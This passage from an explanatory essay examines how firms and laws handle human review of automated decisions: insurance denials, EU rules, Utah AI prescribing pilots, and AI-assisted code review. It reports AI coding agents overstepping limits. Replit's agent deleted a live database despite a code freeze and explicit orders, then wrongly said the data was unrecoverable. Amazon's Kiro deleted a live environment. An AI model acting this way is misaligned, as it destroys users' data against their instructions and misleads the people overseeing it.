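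Wrong denials produce some complaints, but as the Cigna example shows, an insurer that finds and corrects more of them pays out more. A company that lets software approve claims but requires a person to examine every proposed denial is using its reviewers' time to catch errors that would otherwise save it money. It might still do this to keep its customers. Renters can leave Lemonade fairly easily if it treats them badly. But an employee whose company has chosen Cigna usually can't change insurer without giving up the employer's contribution, and a 91-year-old in a nursing facility can't realistically shop for another plan.

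## Laws and permits that require a human reviewer

An insurer that profits from its own wrong denials has no financial reason to pay someone to find them. Some American states now require a person to make the decision to deny coverage, and the European Union has wider rules on automated decisions and the oversight of AI. But a firm can employ reviewers who don't actually review the cases, as Cigna did when its physicians signed denials in an average of 1.2 seconds. Whether a physician who did this would break the law, and whether anyone could prove it, depends on the law's wording.

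### State laws on claim denials

Three state laws concern health insurers that refuse to cover care. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) took effect in January 2025, the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) in October 2025, and the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) at the end of June 2026.

| | California SB 1120 | Arizona HB 2175 | Maryland HB 820 |
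|---|---|---|---|
| Who must decide | A licensed physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | The medical director | A health care provider, under an older section of the insurance code |
| What that person must consider | The treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | No list, but the director must use "independent medical judgment" | No list in the act |
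| Limits on software | May not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | None | May not deny, delay or modify care |
| Minimum time per case | None | None | None |
| Checks on the software's quality | Periodic review, inspection by regulators | None | Review at least every quarter, inspection by the regulator |

Arizona's act would be the hardest to enforce against a physician who signs each denial in seconds. It requires the medical director to "individually review" each denial, which rules out signing fifty at once. But a director who opens each file for two seconds and agrees with the software could claim to have complied. The act also forbids her to rely "solely" on someone else's recommendation, but a glance at the diagnosis might satisfy that. Nebraska's law has a similar weakness, since the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in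 Health Insurance* (2026) describes it as banning AI output as the sole basis for a denial.

The enacted text of Arizona's act doesn't mention AI, though Fox News quotes its sponsor, Julie Willoughby, as saying the law ensures that "a doctor, not a computer" makes medical decisions. A summary from the Arizona House of Representatives describes a version that did ban AI from denying claims.

A physician who signs without opening the patient's record would clearly break California's law, which requires her to decide by "reviewing and considering" specific information. The law also requires the software to use the patient's clinical history and circumstances, where applicable, whereas Cigna's PxDx compared only two codes. An inspector can find out which data a program reads without knowing what the physician did, so the software requirement should be easier to enforce than the physician's duty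 to review. An insurer could reply that its software only sorts claims and that the physician makes the decision, but it would then need evidence that she did.

Maryland bans software from denying care, but an insurer could argue that the physician who signs a batch of denials is the one denying it. The law's reporting rules may have more effect. Every quarter, insurers must tell the state's insurance commissioner how many denials they issued, whether software was used in making them, and how many they overturned on reconsideration. If an insurer reported 100,000 software-assisted denials and employed three physicians, the commissioner would have reason to doubt that they had reviewed each case.

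California gives an insurer at most five business days to decide on planned or continuing care, 72 hours in urgent cases, and 30 days for care the patient has already received. A regulator can detect a late decision by comparing two dates. To prove that a decision was careless, the regulator would need a record of what the physician opened and for how long, and none of the three acts expressly requires insurers to keep one. A minimum review time would help only a little, because a physician could leave the file open while doing something else.

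Penalties also have to be large enough to change the insurer's calculation. If *c* is the cost of a real review, *q* the probability that the regulator discovers a sham one, and *F* the penalty, complying is cheaper only when

*q·F > c*.

Suppose a review takes five minutes of a physician's time at $150 an hour, or $12.50, and the regulator examines one denial in a thousand. For a sham review to cost the insurer more than a real one on average, the penalty for each sham would have to exceed $12,500. It would have to be higher still if real reviews led the insurer to pay claims it would otherwise have refused. California law lets the regulator impose a penalty for each failure, but the section sets no amount.

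State insurance laws also generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through work. Federal rules govern Medicare Advantage, the programme at issue in the UnitedHealth lawsuit. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department, those rules have allowed plans to use algorithms since January 2024, but plans must base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances and have a qualified professional review medical-necessity decisions.

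### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, the company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

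Article 14 also requires a design that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Awareness alone may not help much, since it doesn't prevent approval fatigue. The article doesn't set a rate at which overseers must catch errors or limit how many cases one person may handle.

The EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a system that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The rule resembles Deming's advice to have two people do critical calculations separately. Using a second reviewer roughly doubles the cost of the check, which may be why the EU did not require one for more systems.

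A physician who signed denials in seconds could have every ability that Article 14 lists. She could understand the software and have the authority to override it, but lack the time. A regulator could argue that oversight at that speed isn't effective, or that her employer had not given her the support that Article 26 requires. The Act might not apply to a private health insurer's denials, because its list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but not decisions on claims.

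No court has had to decide how much checking Article 14 requires, because the high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classified as high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

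### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European data-protection authorities wrote in 2018 guidelines that a firm cannot avoid the article by adding an employee who merely clicks "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

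The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case involving SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-reference agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

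The Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to. Under this approach, courts look at how much the score determines the outcome, even if a person at the bank formally makes the decision.

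SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, so the judgment does not directly settle what happens when a firm's own employee follows its own software. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had considered such a case eight months earlier. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers whom its software flagged for fraud, and said that employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic.

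Evidence that employees nearly always follow a score can be ambiguous. If a lender's staff agree with the score in 98 cases out of 100, they may be rubber-stamping it, or the score may usually be right. A firm could lower the agreement rate by telling staff to overturn a few decisions at random, without helping anyone. Giving staff some cases with known errors and counting how many they catch would be more informative.

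Even when Article 22 applies, it does not always require a person to check a decision before it takes effect. A firm may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the customer explicitly consents, or if another law allows it. In the first two cases, the customer can ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result. Reviewing decisions only on request is much cheaper for the firm than reviewing every one, but people who don't suspect an error won't ask, as with insurance appeals.

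### Rights to reach a person

Other laws give customers a right to human service. Spain's customer-service law of December 2025 stops large companies from relying only on automated service and lets callers ask for a person. It also sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes on average. Companies had a year to adapt. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would make companies disclose their use of AI and transfer customers who ask to a person in the United States.

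Since June 2026, EU rules have given people who buy financial services online a similar right when the seller uses tools such as chatbots. They can get human help before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards.

These rights let customers reach a person, but they do not require anyone to review the conversations that a chatbot closes alone. They make it more expensive to cut too many staff, because the company must keep enough people to answer everyone who asks. They may also expose some of the chatbot's mistakes, if employees record why customers asked for a person.

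The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from November 2026, comes closer to requiring review. When a lender uses automated processing to assess whether someone can repay a loan, the applicant can get an explanation from a person, give their own view and ask for a review of the decision. The applicant has to request the review. These rights apply even if automation was only part of the assessment, so a lender can't avoid them by adding a token human step. The directive also covers many buy-now-pay-later loans.

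### Utah's permit for AI prescriptions

Utah lets companies test AI under temporary agreements that waive particular state rules. One agreement allows Nolla Health, a digital health company, to use AI to prescribe acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. The one-year pilot began on 5 October 2026. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system uses photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical data, and can choose only from preapproved treatments. It may not prescribe oral medicines or treat severe acne.

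A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. By one account, this stage ends at the 500th patient, but Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that it covers roughly the next 500, which would extend it to about the 600th. After this stage, physicians check only a weekly sample.

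The schedule first removes the wait for review, then reduces the physician's reading time. Suppose that each patient receives one prescription and that reviewing it takes a physician three minutes at $150 an hour, or $7.50. That is more than the $4.99 subscription that patients pay. In the second stage, the physician still reads every prescription, but patients no longer wait and the physician can review the day's prescriptions in one sitting. Reading time falls only in the third stage, when the physician reviews a weekly sample. If that sample covered 10% of prescriptions, the average cost of review would drop to 75 cents per prescription. For 10,000 patients, with the second stage ending at the 500th, the whole schedule would cost about $10,900 in physician time, compared with $75,000 for reviewing everything.

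In exchange for the saving, Nolla gives up the chance to stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it, and later the chance to find most bad prescriptions. The permit limits the harm by restricting the system to topical treatments for mild and moderate acne. It also keeps much of the loss with the company, which raises *s* in the break-even rule. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's output.

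The first stage is also supposed to show whether the AI is good enough to need less review. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. If they saw the recommendation before forming their own opinion, some of this agreement may be automation bias. Nolla could reduce this bias by having physicians choose a treatment before seeing the system's choice. A hundred patients are too few to rule out rare but serious mistakes, though Fadul points to more than 10,000 cases tested beforehand.

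It also matters whether the system must pass a test to reach the next stage or only treat enough patients. The public accounts of Nolla's pilot define the stages by patient numbers and don't mention an error rate that would stop the company from advancing. Utah has described a stricter condition for an older pilot run by Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials say Doctronic must show consistent safety before review loosens, and that clinicians assess disagreements between the AI and the physician for risk.

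Even simple-looking limits can be hard to interpret. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians review Doctronic's first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 after the fact. But Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes full review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by review of a random sample of about 10%. With twenty classes, physicians would have to approve 5,000 renewals in advance under the second version.

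In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That reason was reasonable at the time, but it won't apply once physicians only check samples, and the state will then have to rely on what the earlier reviews found.

Unlike a firm that quietly cuts its reviewers, Utah sets out in advance how review will shrink, collects monthly reports and limits the pilot to a year. But the state can waive only its own rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal approval.

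### Whether required oversight does more harm than good

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, argues that laws requiring human review can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that most rely on people to oversee algorithms, which people generally do badly. They follow wrong recommendations, override correct ones, and have trouble telling the two apart. If people can't correct the system, requiring them to oversee it provides little protection.

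Green also argues that the requirement can still make the system look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. Without the promise of oversight, the public might have asked whether the agency should use the algorithm at all. Something similar could happen in business. A patient might have been more suspicious of a letter explaining that software had compared two codes than of the signed letters Cigna sent.

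A legal requirement for human review can help people even when the reviewers are mediocre. It gives patients and regulators something to enforce, much as UnitedHealth's promise of physician review did for its members. It also makes refusing care on a large scale expensive, as it did at Cigna before PxDx. Insurers might keep using their software even if the requirement were repealed, because they have strong financial reasons to do so.

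This reply works only if somebody can tell whether a reviewer examined a case or just signed off on it. Batch signing at Cigna avoided the cost of review while making it look as if review had taken place. Green's argument is therefore strongest against laws like Arizona's, which depend on a physician's judgement but give regulators no direct way to observe it. It is weaker against California's rules on what the software must consider, because an inspector can check those without trusting the reviewer.

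Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they use it, with evidence that the people assigned to oversee it can do so effectively, and then submit that justification to public review. An insurer could produce such evidence by testing its medical directors, at their normal working speed, on denials with known mistakes.

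## Amazon and Replit: checks added after outages and data loss

Amazon and Replit both tightened their control of AI coding tools after failures, though no regulator ordered them to. Amazon's retail site failed several times in one week of March 2026, and the company reportedly responded with more human review. Replit's AI agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, and the company responded mainly with technical barriers. Neither case is an example of rehiring. Amazon had cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, so any extra reviewing fell to the remaining engineers.

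### Kiro and the December interruption

In an earlier incident, in mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Kiro deleted the environment it was working in and rebuilt it, which interrupted a cost calculator for AWS customers for 13 hours.

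Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, meaning wrongly set access permissions. It said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false". Earlier, according to The Decoder, it had said only that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

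The permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment, but they don't explain why it did so. Amazon says that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting. That check is weak if the person who answers is the engineer who wants the job finished, and Amazon has not said whether anyone approved this deletion. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems customers use. Amazon did not specify in its statement whether the second engineer examines each change or only the request for access.

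### The retail outages of March 2026

On 5 March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app broke down for nearly six hours. Customers could not check out, see prices or open their account details. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 users complained to the outage tracker Downdetector, a count that excludes people who gave up without complaining. Amazon attributed the failure to a faulty release of new code to the live site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents that week.

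Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, devoted the weekly technology meeting on 10 March to the outages and asked staff to attend, which is normally optional. The Financial Times saw a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg reports that someone deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting. That person could have been trying to hide the problem or correcting a mistake.

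Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer made a change based on inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let one team's error spread too far, but the bad advice still contributed to the failure.

Amazon's reply covers only outages within a single week, while Roytburg says the pattern in the original briefing note went back to the third quarter of 2025. AI tools could have contributed to several incidents over those months but to only one in March.

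Some engineers gave the Financial Times another explanation, saying that job cuts had left their units with more incidents needing a rapid response each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. If the engineers are right, the company had too few people for additional reviews.

### What Amazon ordered

According to the Financial Times, the briefing note said junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and told Rogelberg that no such sign-off was required.

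Other reports describe checks for particular systems. Roytburg, citing CNBC, says Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing Business Insider's report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. The reset required engineers to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it.

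If the reset applied to every change in those systems, Amazon's denial could be literally true. Engineers using AI would face more review, but so would everyone else working on them. A rule for all changes is also easier to apply than one for AI-assisted changes. Engineers who read an AI tool's advice and then write the code themselves may not think of the result as AI-assisted, so the wiki mistake could have gone through without the reported sign-off.

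If the reset began around the time of the meeting, its 90 days ended in early June. Amazon does not seem to have said publicly whether it then dropped the second review, extended it or made it permanent. In April, Business Insider's *Read Amazon's 6 internal tenets for AI adoption* (2026) quoted a general promise by the company to give up performance and cost improvements to "maintain human understanding and traceability". Keeping that promise would not necessarily require a person to approve the code.

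In October, Terkowitz told Amazon's engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (2026) that AI would be at the centre of their work. Terkowitz also wrote that the numbers of code changes and reviews are deeply flawed measures, and warned of harm if managers turn them into targets. An engineer whose manager counts completed reviews has a reason to approve changes quickly, which would weaken any rule requiring two reviews.

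### What the extra reviews would cost

The reported sign-off rule would have taken a lot of senior engineers' time. People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates* reports more than 2,100 retail engineering teams. Suppose each team has six junior and mid-level engineers, each making five AI-assisted changes a week, and a senior engineer paid $150 an hour spends fifteen minutes checking each change. Six per team implies 12,600 junior and mid-level engineers, which is plausible for a company that had over 35,000 software engineers in 2022, according to Orosz's *Inside Amazon's Engineering Culture* (2022).

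The table's second row reflects Amazon's goal, reported by People Matters, for most teams to release software three times as fast. The figures for the reset are based on the assumption that each critical system gets twenty changes a week and each change takes an extra half hour to review.

| Check | Changes a week | Reviewer hours a week | Cost over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior sign-off, all retail teams | 63,000 | 15,750 | $30 million |
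| The same, with three times as many changes | 189,000 | 47,250 | $91 million |
| Extra review on 335 critical systems | 6,700 | 3,350 | $6.5 million |

If each team had two senior engineers, the sign-off rule would take each of them just under four hours a week, or more than eleven if the number of changes tripled. The rule would add less work where senior engineers already read these changes. These figures leave out the time that finished changes would spend waiting for review.

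Amazon has given no public figure for lost orders, but its accounts allow a rough estimate of the loss. Amazon (2026) reported North American sales of $104.1 billion for the first quarter, about $48 million an hour. If the outage stopped all of these sales for six hours, it interrupted about $289 million at that rate. Some income, such as subscriptions, continues during an outage, and many customers return later. If Amazon lost half of the interrupted sales for good, and would have kept 20% of that money after costs, the outage cost it about $29 million.

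The broad sign-off rule would therefore cost about as much over 90 days as one long outage. If such an outage would otherwise happen every 90 days and either check would prevent half of them, each check would save about $14.5 million per period. That is less than half the cost of the broad rule but more than twice the cost of the extra review on critical systems. If long outages came only once a year, either check would save about $3.6 million per 90 days, less than it would cost. A temporary check makes sense on these figures, because Amazon had just had a bad week and didn't yet know whether failures had become more common.

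The comparison favors the sign-off rule, which could have stopped the six-hour outage only if an AI tool had contributed to that change. But the comparison leaves out smaller outages, lasting damage to customers' trust, and the losses of independent merchants who sell through Amazon. Amazon still bears much of the loss itself, as Ford does with recalls.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit lets people build and publish software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had been using Replit for nine days when the agent deleted his app's live database. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

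Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. SaaStr reports that the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters, and Fortune (2025) reports that it was also explicitly told not to proceed without human approval. Afterwards the agent generated an apology and a claim that it had panicked, but text that a model generates after the event is weak evidence of why it ran the command. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which he then recovered himself.

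The instructions called for human review, but the software did not enforce it. Lemkin's test version and the live app also shared a database, which he hadn't realised, so a command issued during development destroyed real records.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within days the company began giving each app separate databases for testing and live use, which Masad said in a post quoted by The Stack was "to prevent this categorically". It also improved its tools for restoring earlier versions and gave the agent access to Replit's documentation so it would be less likely to misinform customers about recovery. Masad said Replit was working on a planning mode in which the agent could discuss changes but not make them.

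SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. If the user can switch back to the ordinary mode, the agent can change code again, so the freeze depends on the user remembering not to switch. A real freeze would block changes in every mode until an authorised person lifted it.

By December 2026, Replit's documentation stated that the agent cannot modify the production database and can read it only through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure, such as removing a column, still reach the live app when the user publishes a new version. Before applying them, Replit warns about any that could remove data, lets the user test the app on an updated copy of the production database, and requires the user's approval.

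Replit has kept human approval for publishing, where live data is most at risk, instead of requiring it at every step. The approval still depends on the user's knowledge. If a developer renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when Replit asks, Replit deletes the column's data. Many of Replit's customers use an agent because they can't program, and some may not understand the warning they are approving.

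### When a barrier can replace a human check

A firm can replace human approval with a technical barrier when it can define the forbidden action in advance and the agent doesn't need that action to do its work. An agent building an app can experiment on test data, so Replit could remove its write access to live data without making it much less useful. A human reviewer might be persuaded by the agent's reasons or grow tired of checking requests, but the barrier blocks the command every time.

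The barrier has to be outside the agent's control. Lemkin's warnings were part of the text the agent read, and it could act against them. Database permissions apply regardless of what the agent reads or writes. But people can set permissions wrongly, as Amazon says happened with Kiro, so someone has to check them. An engineer could log in with the agent's permissions and try to delete a harmless test record in the live system. This check takes a few minutes after each change to the permissions, far less time than approving every command.

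Good backups can make approval unnecessary by reducing the loss from a mistake. Suppose that one request in 1,000 would wrongly delete data worth $50,000, and that a reviewer catches half of these. Each review prevents an average loss of $25, so a one-minute check costing $2 is worthwhile. If the firm can restore the data and the interruption costs only $1,000, the same check prevents an average loss of 50 cents, which is less than it costs. This works only for reversible harm. A backup can't recall a payment or make leaked customer records private again, and it helps little if the user believes that restoring is impossible, as in Lemkin's case.

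Barriers help Amazon less because its engineers have to change the live site as part of their jobs. The company can limit how far a bad change spreads, which by its own account was the fault in the wiki incident. For example, it could release each change to 1% of customers and reverse it automatically if their orders fell. That would catch a broken checkout page within minutes, but it would miss prices mistakenly set too low, because orders would rise. A person who knew the right price would have to notice the error.

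## Code review when AI writes most of the code

At most software companies, a second engineer reads code changes before they go live. AI tools have sped up writing code much more than reading it, so changes now arrive faster than people can check them. Amazon reportedly responded to its outages by having senior engineers read more of the changes. Other organisations have let an automated reviewer approve changes, ranked changes by risk, stopped reading code altogether or discouraged outsiders from submitting so many changes.

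### What a pull request is for

An engineer who wants to change shared code opens a pull request, which shows colleagues the lines the change would add and remove. A colleague reads them and either asks for corrections or approves the change. Once it is approved, the author merges it into the shared code. If the software blocks any merge without that approval, the process has a human in the loop in the strict sense.

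Reviewers look for defects, but code review has other benefits. *Should humans still review all your code?* (Holkeri, 2026) lists sharing knowledge, spreading ownership and keeping everyone's methods consistent. A reviewer learns how part of the system works and, by approving the change, takes on some of the responsibility for it.

Reviewers were never especially good at finding deep errors. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites research at Microsoft in which reviewers mostly commented on style, small improvements and the code author's intentions. It also cites an estimate that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review.

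### How the load outruns the reviewers

The following figures are made up. A team of four engineers receives 24 pull requests a week and spends 30 minutes reviewing each, for a total of 12 hours, or three hours per person. AI tools then triple the number of pull requests to 72 and make each change larger, so a review takes 45 minutes. Reviewing now takes 54 hours a week, or 13.5 hours per person, about a third of the working week.

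If the team still sets aside only 12 hours, it can review 16 changes properly and leave the other 56 in a queue that grows every week, spend ten minutes on each change, or merge most of them unread. Skipping reviews shortens the queue, so a team with short waiting times may have plenty of reviewers or may have stopped reviewing.

### What the 2026 data show

The most detailed independent figures come from an unnamed software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers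 had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviewers commented on 39% of pull requests before and 21% after. They approved about half without comment throughout. A silent approval may mean the reviewer found nothing wrong, but it leaves no evidence that she looked at the code.

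People at this company still reviewed more code than before. With 3.1 times the volume, those shares imply that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests, and that about 1.7 times as many received a written comment. But about nine times as many had no human review.

The company's spending suggests why. In April 2026 it paid $856 per developer for one AI coding tool, and each active developer opened about 44 pull requests, so the tool cost roughly $19 per pull request. A half-hour review at $120 an hour costs $60, about three times as much as the AI use that helped produce the change. The company also measured success by merged pull requests, which gave reviewers a reason to approve changes and no credit for reading them carefully.

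Most other large datasets come from companies that sell software to engineering managers. Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) compares code changes that people wrote alone, changes they wrote with AI help, and changes that an agent wrote and submitted itself.

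| Source | Sample | Size of pull requests | Waiting and review | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 802 developers at one company | Median up from 35 to 61 lines | AI-written changes take about 20% longer from first human review to merging | Share of changes that undo earlier ones slightly lower |
| Faros AI (vendor) | 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams | Average up 51% | Median wait for a first review up 157%, median time in review up 442% | Bugs per developer up 54%, incidents per pull request up 243% |
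| LinearB (vendor), 75th percentiles for size and time | 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams | 408 lines with AI help, 157 without | Agents' changes wait 1,055 minutes for a reviewer, unassisted ones 201 | Agents' changes less than half as likely to be merged |

Holkeri, a product manager at Swarmia, another analytics vendor, reports similar growth. Across more than 1,450 organisations, the median pull request roughly doubled in length between early 2025 and early 2026.

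The vendors' figures on waiting are easier to accept than their figures on defects. Faros AI reports that incidents per pull request more than tripled while monthly incidents rose by 58%. If both figures described the same teams, those teams would have merged less than half as many pull requests as before, yet the company also reports that each developer merged 16% more. The figures probably come from different groups of teams, or from averages skewed by a few extreme teams. Bugs per pull request rose by 29%, but the average size of a pull request rose by more, so bugs per line of changed code may have fallen.

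The report's most quoted finding is that 31% more pull requests merge without any review. This is a relative increase, so if 10% merged unreviewed before, about 13% would now.

CodeRabbit, which sells an automated reviewer, examined 470 open-source pull requests and found an average of 10.83 issues in each AI-generated one and 6.45 in each human-written one. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) repeats these figures, but a count per pull request would exaggerate the difference in quality if the AI-generated changes were longer. In LeadDev's own survey, 29% of respondents thought reviews took longer with AI, 24% thought they took less time, and 47% saw no change. These answers don't necessarily contradict the large increases in Faros's data, which measure how long a pull request stays in review, including the hours when nobody is reading it.

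At the company that He and colleagues studied, quality did not obviously fall as human review declined. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would reveal a sudden collapse in quality, but not slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, or defects that nobody has noticed yet.

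Open-source projects show a different trend. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests that had no human review on public GitHub projects fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. However, 40% of the agents' changes were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work. Whether agents' changes get more independent review than human-written ones depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. She can examine the change and stop it, so this is human review, but she is less independent of the work than a colleague would be.

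In open-source projects for AI research, much of the unreviewed code comes from a few prolific contributors. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappears when contributors are weighted equally instead of by how many changes they submit. The review rate fell below 30% for the contributors who submitted the most.

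The volume of AI-written code is still growing, and the review of some of it is becoming harder to study. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's figure of more than 17 million pull requests opened by agents in June 2026. It also describes Delta, a tool from the software company Zed in which developers write and review changes inside conversations with an agent. Zed turned off pull requests for Delta's own code, and 33 people had made 570 changes to that code by mid-September. Studies that count reviews from pull requests will miss all of these changes, whether or not a person read them.

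### The shortcuts developers take

An approval in the records doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025 about how they check the work of coding agents. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did. The researchers grouped the answers into themes over three rounds.

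The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They planned the task with it beforehand and checked the result afterwards, and they saved time on checking in four ways.

Some participants treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do. Reading a plan is much quicker than reading the code, and one developer said he looked only at the plan and the result and did not care what happened in between. But other participants described agents that forgot earlier decisions or made changes nobody had asked for, and a plan wouldn't show either problem.

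They also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer suggested that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code. He added that people would then have to review the tests and take full responsibility for them.

The third shortcut was to look for signs of trouble by skimming summaries, file lists and the agent's stated reasons. This can reveal a missing file but is unlikely to reveal a wrong condition in the middle of a function.

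Finally, developers trusted the agent most on unfamiliar work, such as using a software library they did not know. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and said he "reviewed every line and they looked legit". Company records would show a complete human review, though he admitted he was not qualified to judge Go code. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed.

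One developer, however, approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues relied on him to know what it did. Developers who read carefully had to reread the code after each correction, since the agent might have changed other parts while fixing the problem.

The interviews had too few participants to show how common the shortcuts are, and the researchers did not measure how many errors the developers missed. The agents were also weaker than today's, and most of the tasks were small. Better agents make each shortcut safer, but they also produce more code, which gives people more reason to take shortcuts.

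### Approving what the automated reviewer passes

Many companies now run an automated reviewer on every pull request before a person sees it. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, names Cloudflare, Faire and HubSpot among those that built their own. Developers have also told him that their colleagues approve a change when the automated reviewer has no real comments, and that those who still read changes carefully feel overloaded. He does not report this at any of the three companies, and he gives no defect figures for them.

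In that arrangement the software makes the decision and a person signs it, much as Cigna's physicians signed batches of denials. The company that He and colleagues studied eventually stopped requiring human approval for some changes and let AI approve them. This is more honest, because the records then show which code no person has read, and it saves the minute or two an engineer spends opening a page to click "approve".

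Having people carefully read a random sample of pull requests would show how many defects the automated reviewer misses. For the team with 72 pull requests a week, a 2% sample would mean reading one or two a week, which is manageable but would take months to produce a useful estimate. At the same rate, a company with thousands of changes a week would have one within days.

### Ranking changes by risk

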